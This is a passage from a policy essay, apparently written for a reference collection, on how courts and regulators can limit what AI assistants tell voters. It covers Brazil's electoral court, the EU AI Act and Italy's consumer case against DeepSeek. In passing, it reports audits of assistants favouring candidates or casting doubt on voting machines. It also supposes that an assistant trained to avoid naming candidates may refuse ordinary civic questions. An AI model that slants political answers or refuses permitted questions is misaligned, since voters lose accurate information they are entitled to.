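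A court that orders a company to restrict an assistant's answers in one country should not expect the restriction to work perfectly. In a 2019 case about removing links from Google's search results, the EU's Court of Justice held that Google did not have to remove the links worldwide, but had to prevent or at least seriously discourage users in the EU from finding them. A reasonable equivalent for an assistant would be to check the country of both the connection and the account, without having to identify every VPN user.

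Brazilians who live abroad complicate a limit based on location, because they can vote for president at consulates. About 697,000 had registered to do so in 2022, less than half a per cent of the electorate. Lula won that year's runoff by 2.1 million votes, about three times their number, so voting advice to them could decide only a much closer election. Even so, the limit leaves them without the protection the ban gives other voters.

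The alternative is to limit answers by subject, so that the assistant recommends no Brazilian candidate to anyone in any country. That would cover Brazilians abroad, travellers and VPN users. But it would also withhold an answer from an American in Chicago who is curious about Brazilian politics, which is the kind of effect that Rumble and Trump Media complain about. Applying the subject limit only to connections from Brazil and accounts registered there would avoid most of that problem and still reach many Brazilians on holiday. It would miss emigrants who have opened accounts with a foreign phone number.

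Limits based on location also fail when voters use a model through another company's product. If a Brazilian news site runs its assistant on a model rented through an API, the model's developer may see only the IP address of the site's server, which could be in Virginia. The news site knows more about its readers, so it would have to apply the limit itself.

None of this works for a model that a voter has downloaded, such as one that DeepSeek publishes, because the copy has no location check. A court could order a Brazilian hosting company to stop offering such a model to the public, but it could do very little about a copy on a voter's laptop.

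## What the electoral case shows about regulating AI sector by sector

A government can let its health, finance and election regulators each handle AI in their own field, or it can put one authority in charge of all AI. Brazil took the first approach with elections, mostly because Congress had not created a general authority. The results support a limited version of sector-specific oversight, in which an election authority regulates what assistants tell voters and a different body supervises how companies build and test the models.

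### Four claims for sector-specific oversight

Someone defending the TSE's approach could make four claims about an election authority:

1. It already has a legal mandate for the field.
2. It knows the harm better than a general AI regulator would.
3. It can act faster than a legislature.
4. It can require a certain behaviour from the system and leave the engineering to the provider.

The first claim is only half true, because a mandate over elections does not extend to AI companies. The TSE had to stretch provisions on advertising to cover assistants. The election commissions of South Korea and the Philippines regulated only campaigners, and India's commission has the broadest constitutional power of them all but has not used it on an assistant. However, the TSE's mandate came with enforcement machinery that a new AI authority would need years to build: judges on duty during the campaign,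 parties with a right to sue, and a procedure that produced an order against Meta two days after the tests of its assistant.

Election authorities know a great deal about voting. They set the deadlines and hold the official list of candidates, so they can spot a factual error immediately. They know much less about bias in a language model, which only shows up across many answers. The best European test of that bias came from the Dutch data protection authority. Michelotti and Dourado doubt that the TSE can keep up with AI, partly because its judges have limited technical expertise. The wording of the ban supports their concern. It forbids assistants to "rank" candidates but leaves unclear whether a neutral list counts as ranking. Trying to score a few hundred answers beforehand would have revealed the problem.

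The TSE acted quickly, going from public consultation to final rule in about six weeks. Congress put off its vote on a general AI bill until after the elections, according to Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026), while companies had to follow the TSE's rules at once. In the European Union, the Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the Act's rules for systems intended to influence votes will apply from December 2027, more than six and a half years later.

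But the TSE can normally change its rules only once per election. Meta replaced the model behind its assistant about a month after the 2026 deadline. If the new model had caused a problem that the rules did not cover, the court would have had to wait for the 2028 elections or ignore the deadline, as it did in 2022. Michelotti and Dourado call the Brazilian model "reactive, episodic and case-specific" for similar reasons. The TSE could reduce the problem by keeping the resolution short and putting test methods and sample answers in a separate document that it can revise at any time. Its July order on compliance plans already worked somewhat like this.

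The fourth claim holds up best. A rule about behaviour applies to any model, and a court can check compliance without knowing how the model works. Justice Bellizze did not need to understand Meta AI's training to order Meta to treat both candidates alike. But such a rule misses any behaviour its drafters did not foresee. FGV found that assistants nearly always mentioned Lula before Flávio Bolsonaro, and no rule clearly allows or forbids this.

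### One model, many regulators

The main objection to sector-specific oversight is that the same model answers questions in every sector. If a voter asks, "My candidate says this vaccine is dangerous. Is she right?", a health regulator would want the assistant to correct the false claim clearly, but on the broad reading of the TSE's ban, that correction would count as disfavouring a candidate. Regulators could also disagree about records, since an election court needs full conversations as evidence while a data protection authority wants companies to keep as little as possible about people's politics.

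These conflicts multiply when foreign authorities also regulate an assistant. If 50 countries each had a rule that applied only during a two-month campaign once every four years, an average of about two campaigns would be under way at any time. A provider would need permanent controls for each country rather than an "election version" used for a few weeks, and a small company could find this harder than following the rules themselves. Extra training to satisfy one regulator can also change answers that no regulator complained about. For example, an assistant trained to avoid naming candidates may start to refuse ordinary questions about how a parliament works.

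It makes sense to divide the regulation of AI according to what each kind of authority can examine. An election authority can check an assistant's answers, warnings and links to official sources, and it can demand logs and the results of the provider's own tests about elections. It has no good way to judge the training data, the model's security against theft, or whether the model could help someone attack a power grid. These matters affect every sector, and some need attention before the model's release, when there are no conversations with voters to examine.

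An election authority can notice that an assistant favours one candidate, but only a body with access to models before release can require a developer to measure how persuasive a new one is. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary document that helps developers comply with the AI Act, lists large-scale manipulation among the systemic risks they should assess. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that developers must also assign four responsibilities for systemic risk (oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance) and give the people concerned enough money, staff and computing power. An election court would have little reason to ask who holds these responsibilities at OpenAI and little ability to judge the answer.

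Some harms that appear in elections don't need an election rule. The TSE forbids AI systems from making sexual images of candidates. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists an EU ban, in force since 2 December 2026, on AI systems that generate such images of anyone without consent. The general rule protects candidates just as well, and it also protects people who aren't running for office.

### Italy's consumer case against DeepSeek

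Outside elections, Italy's competition and consumer protection authority, the AGCM, opened an investigation into DeepSeek in June 2025 for allegedly failing to warn users clearly enough that its assistant can make things up. By January 2026 the authority had closed the case without finding that DeepSeek had broken the law, after the company made binding commitments to give clearer and more prominent warnings.

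The AGCM could act without a law on AI because ordinary rules on unfair commercial practices already required companies to tell consumers what they need to know about a product. Those rules also had penalties, including fines of up to €10 million for breaking a commitment, whereas the TSE had a ban without a penalty. Although DeepSeek had rebuffed Italy's data protection authority in January 2025, it negotiated with the AGCM a few months later.

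The AGCM also asked for much less than the TSE did. A warning is easy to display and check, and the authority did not have to decide which answers were wrong. But DeepSeek could comply without making its assistant more accurate. If the TSE had required only a warning that assistants may favour some candidates, it would probably have had better compliance but less effect on voters.

Health regulators may lack authority over a general-purpose assistant, even if they seem better placed to judge its answers. Medical device law in the United States and the EU depends largely on whether a company intends its software for a medical purpose, so a general-purpose assistant can fall outside it even though many people ask about their symptoms. The EU's rules on elections raise the same difficulty with intention.

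### When the authority is judging itself

An election authority has an interest that a medicines regulator usually lacks, because some of the claims it polices are about its own work. The TSE designs and runs Brazil's voting machines, and its rules on false claims about the electoral process cover claims about those machines. In 2012, during the court's own public security test, a team from the University of Brasília worked out the order in which a machine had recorded its votes. The TSE later changed the software. An assistant that mentions this would be accurate, but its answer could make a voter trust the machines less. If someone complained, the TSE would decide whether the answer was acceptable, even though it had built the flawed software.

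The TSE should still respond to false claims about the voting machines, which have done real damage in Brazil. Two audits in September 2026 found assistants casting doubt on the voting system. But a rule against false claims may also discourage accurate criticism, as when the Kerala police requested removals over a genuine election document. A cautious provider might go further than any regulator asked and have its assistant praise the voting system whatever the question.

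**Political ties** are a separate concern. Michelotti and Dourado object that the overlap between the TSE and the Supreme Federal Court gives a small group of judges broad power over both elections and technology. Brazil's president appoints the Supreme Federal Court's justices and picks two of the TSE's other judges from lists of lawyers that the Supreme Federal Court draws up. In 2026, the president was also a candidate.

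The TSE's record on this is mixed. In June 2023 it voted five to two to bar Jair Bolsonaro from office until 2030 over his attacks on the voting machines. One dissenter was Nunes Marques, whom Bolsonaro had appointed to the Supreme Federal Court. His dissent is not evidence of his motives, since the other dissenter was not a Bolsonaro appointee to that court. In November 2026, with Nunes Marques as its president, the TSE unanimously fined Meta in a case that Lula's coalition had brought. But suspicion alone can make a ruling less useful, because a decision about bias has to convince the side that lost.

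Critics of the TSE have proposed some safeguards. Michelotti and Dourado argue that the court should not regulate AI alone. Boselli and colleagues want the companies' compliance plans published. This would also help guard against the court's self-interest, because outsiders could see whether a company had promised to suppress criticism of the court. The TSE should publish any order or informal request about an assistant's answers, with a delay if an investigation requires it.

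Another safeguard would be to limit what the authority can demand. It could require correct answers about dates, polling places and documents, which anyone can verify, but have no say over opinions about its own performance. Judges who do not sit on the TSE could decide disputed claims about the voting machines, using evidence from independent engineers. That would be slower, which is a serious drawback in the last week of a campaign. For bias between candidates, the best protection is probably for a university to run the tests, so that neither the court nor the provider chooses which answers to count.

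### How the EU AI Act treats voting advice

The EU's AI Act divides regulation in roughly the way the electoral record suggests. One part covers particular uses of AI, and another covers general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini, whatever people use them for.

The EU applies its strictest rules short of a ban to "high-risk" uses. These include systems intended to influence the outcome of an election or how people vote, if voters see the output directly. According to the European Commission's *Recital 62*, the purpose is to protect the right to vote from "undue external interference". The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, document how it works, keep logs, allow for human oversight and reach a suitable level of accuracy. The EU therefore permits an assistant that recommends parties if it meets these requirements, while Brazil's ban does not allow this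 option.

Whether an AI system is high-risk under the Act depends on the word "intended". The European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 give examples in *Administration of justice and democratic processes*. Under the draft, an AI system that asks voters for their views and presents the closest party is high-risk, as is a chatbot that a campaign builds to win people over. A chatbot that gives neutral information for an election authority is not high-risk, and neither is a tool that drafts slogans for a party to review and send out itself. The treatment of slogans is close to how the narrow reading of the TSE's ban would treat a campaign speech. Germany's Wahl-O-Mat is probably not high-risk either, because it applies a fixed formula and the Act defines AI as a system that infers how to produce its output.

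General-purpose assistants are hard to classify. EPD, a network of organisations that support democracy, reports in *Intentionality Unlocked* (2026) that the draft excludes an assistant with sufficient safeguards, such as clearly refusing to give voting advice. EPD infers that an assistant without such safeguards can count as a voting advice tool and fall within the high-risk category, but criticises the draft for never stating this as a clear rule. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) argues instead that the user of a multi-purpose system, not the provider, determines its intended purpose, because the user chooses what to do with it.

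EPD's reading fits the Act better. The amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) defines the intended purpose as the use "intended by the provider", as shown in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. If a voter at home set the purpose instead, hardly anyone would have duties, because the Act exempts people who use AI for purely personal reasons. But a provider that says nothing about elections could argue that it never intended to influence them. The guidelines will not settle this. According to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, they will remain non-binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation of the Act.

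If EPD is right, a provider can avoid the high-risk rules by making its assistant decline requests for voting advice. Many will do this because it is cheaper than meeting the requirements. The result would be close to that of Brazil's ban, read narrowly, but each company would decide for itself, and one that wanted to offer tested, well-sourced advice could still do so.

The rules on general-purpose models work separately. Developers must document their models and give information to companies that build on them. For models with systemic risk, by default those trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, developers must also test for dangerous capabilities, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The European Commission's AI Office supervises the developers. These duties apply even if no one asks the model about an election, and they cover matters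 that an electoral court cannot observe.

Election authorities have only a small role in enforcing the EU's AI Act. The Act assigns supervision of election-related AI systems to national data protection authorities or bodies with similar independence. Its 2026 amendments also gave the AI Office exclusive competence over certain AI systems in very large platforms and search engines, according to NetLaw's *The EU's AI Act Is Already Changing*. That may well include ChatGPT, given its designation in August. Ireland has sensibly named its Electoral Commission among the bodies that may request documents about high-risk systems to protect fundamental rights, which lets the commission apply its knowledge of elections without having to supervise the technology.

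**The election rules are not yet in force.** They were due in August 2026, but EUR-Lex's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law of 8 July, postponed them by 16 months, to 2 December 2027. That is too late for the French presidential election in April 2027 and the Polish parliamentary election due that autumn. The rules on general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine the models' developers since August 2026.

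The delay happened partly because the technical standards were not ready. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and that only one of the standards had appeared by October 2026. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the amendments were mostly cosmetic and that the EU only gained time. That seems fair for voting advice, because the postponement did not clarify when an assistant is "intended" to influence votes.

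The EU has also moved towards sector-specific oversight of AI in machinery. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains that the amendments put this AI mainly under the machinery rules, because applying both those rules and the AI Act might create overlaps. That makes sense for a factory robot, which has one main use and a regulator that already inspects it. It would work less well for an assistant that answers questions about elections, medicine and tax in the same conversation.

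### Brazil's Bill 2338

Brazil's proposed general AI law, Bill 2338/2023, would give sector regulators more power than the EU does. The data protection agency, the ANPD, would coordinate a national system of AI governance (SIA). Regulators in fields such as health, banking and telecoms would write and enforce the rules for their own sectors, and the ANPD would cover activities that have no regulator. A council would bring the authorities together to resolve conflicts. The bill also sets separate duties for general-purpose models, with stricter duties for those that pose systemic risk.

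President Lula's government sent Congress a companion bill on the SIA on 8 December 2025, according to IAB Nacional's *Indicação nº 121/2025* (2026). The Constitution requires most bills that give executive bodies new duties to come from the president, which probably explains why the government did not rely on the Senate's text alone.

| | EU AI Act | Bill 2338, as the Senate passed it |
|---|---|---|
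| Voting advice | High-risk if the system is intended to influence votes | No election category in the list of high-risk uses |
| General-purpose models | Separate duties, stricter for systemic risk | Separate duties, stricter for systemic risk |
| Coordinating authority | The Commission's AI Office, with national authorities | The ANPD, with sector regulators |
| Role of election authorities | Small, and mostly up to each country | Not clearly defined |
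| Maximum fine for most violations | €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | 2 per cent of the group's revenue in Brazil, up to R$50 million per violation |
| Status in early December 2026 | In force, but the high-risk election rules start in December 2027 | Passed by the Senate, pending in the lower house |

The TSE fits awkwardly into the bill because it regulates a field, as a sector regulator does, but belongs to the judiciary, and an executive agency such as the ANPD could hardly coordinate a court. If the TSE stays outside the SIA, there would be no obvious place to resolve the conflicts over records and corrections. If it joins, its judges might have to rule on policies they had helped negotiate. A looser arrangement would probably work better, in which the ANPD tests assistants and shares the results while the TSE keeps its power to decide cases.

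The bill has moved slowly. The Senate approved it unanimously in December 2024 (Jornal Empresas & Negócios, 2026). A special committee in the lower house ended 2025 without voting on it, although the committee's rapporteur had said it would (Correio Braziliense, *IA pode gerar novo embate entre os Poderes*, 2025). In June 2026 the speaker, Hugo Motta, postponed the vote again and said progress depended on talks with the Senate (Lins, *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*, 2026). By October, deputies had attached 37 other proposals to the bill (Senado Notícias, *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada*, 2026). Michelotti and Dourado blame part of the delay on heavy lobbying by the technology industry.

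In mid-November, after the elections, Motta was preparing a vote on a different bill, which would give the competition authority, Cade, more power over large digital platforms (Vilanova, 2026, *Votação do PL das big techs deverá ficar para a próxima semana*). If both bills pass, a company such as Google could answer to Cade, the ANPD and the TSE for different features of the same assistant.

Bill 2338 will not lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027, because the lower house's rules exempt bills that come from the Senate. If deputies change the text, it has to go back to the senators. That would give Congress a chance to fix the weakest part of the TSE's position. A short provision could authorise the court to set rules for AI assistants during campaigns, define what counts as a voting recommendation and set a fine for violations. The TSE would no longer have to treat a private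 answer as advertising, and providers would know the penalty they face.
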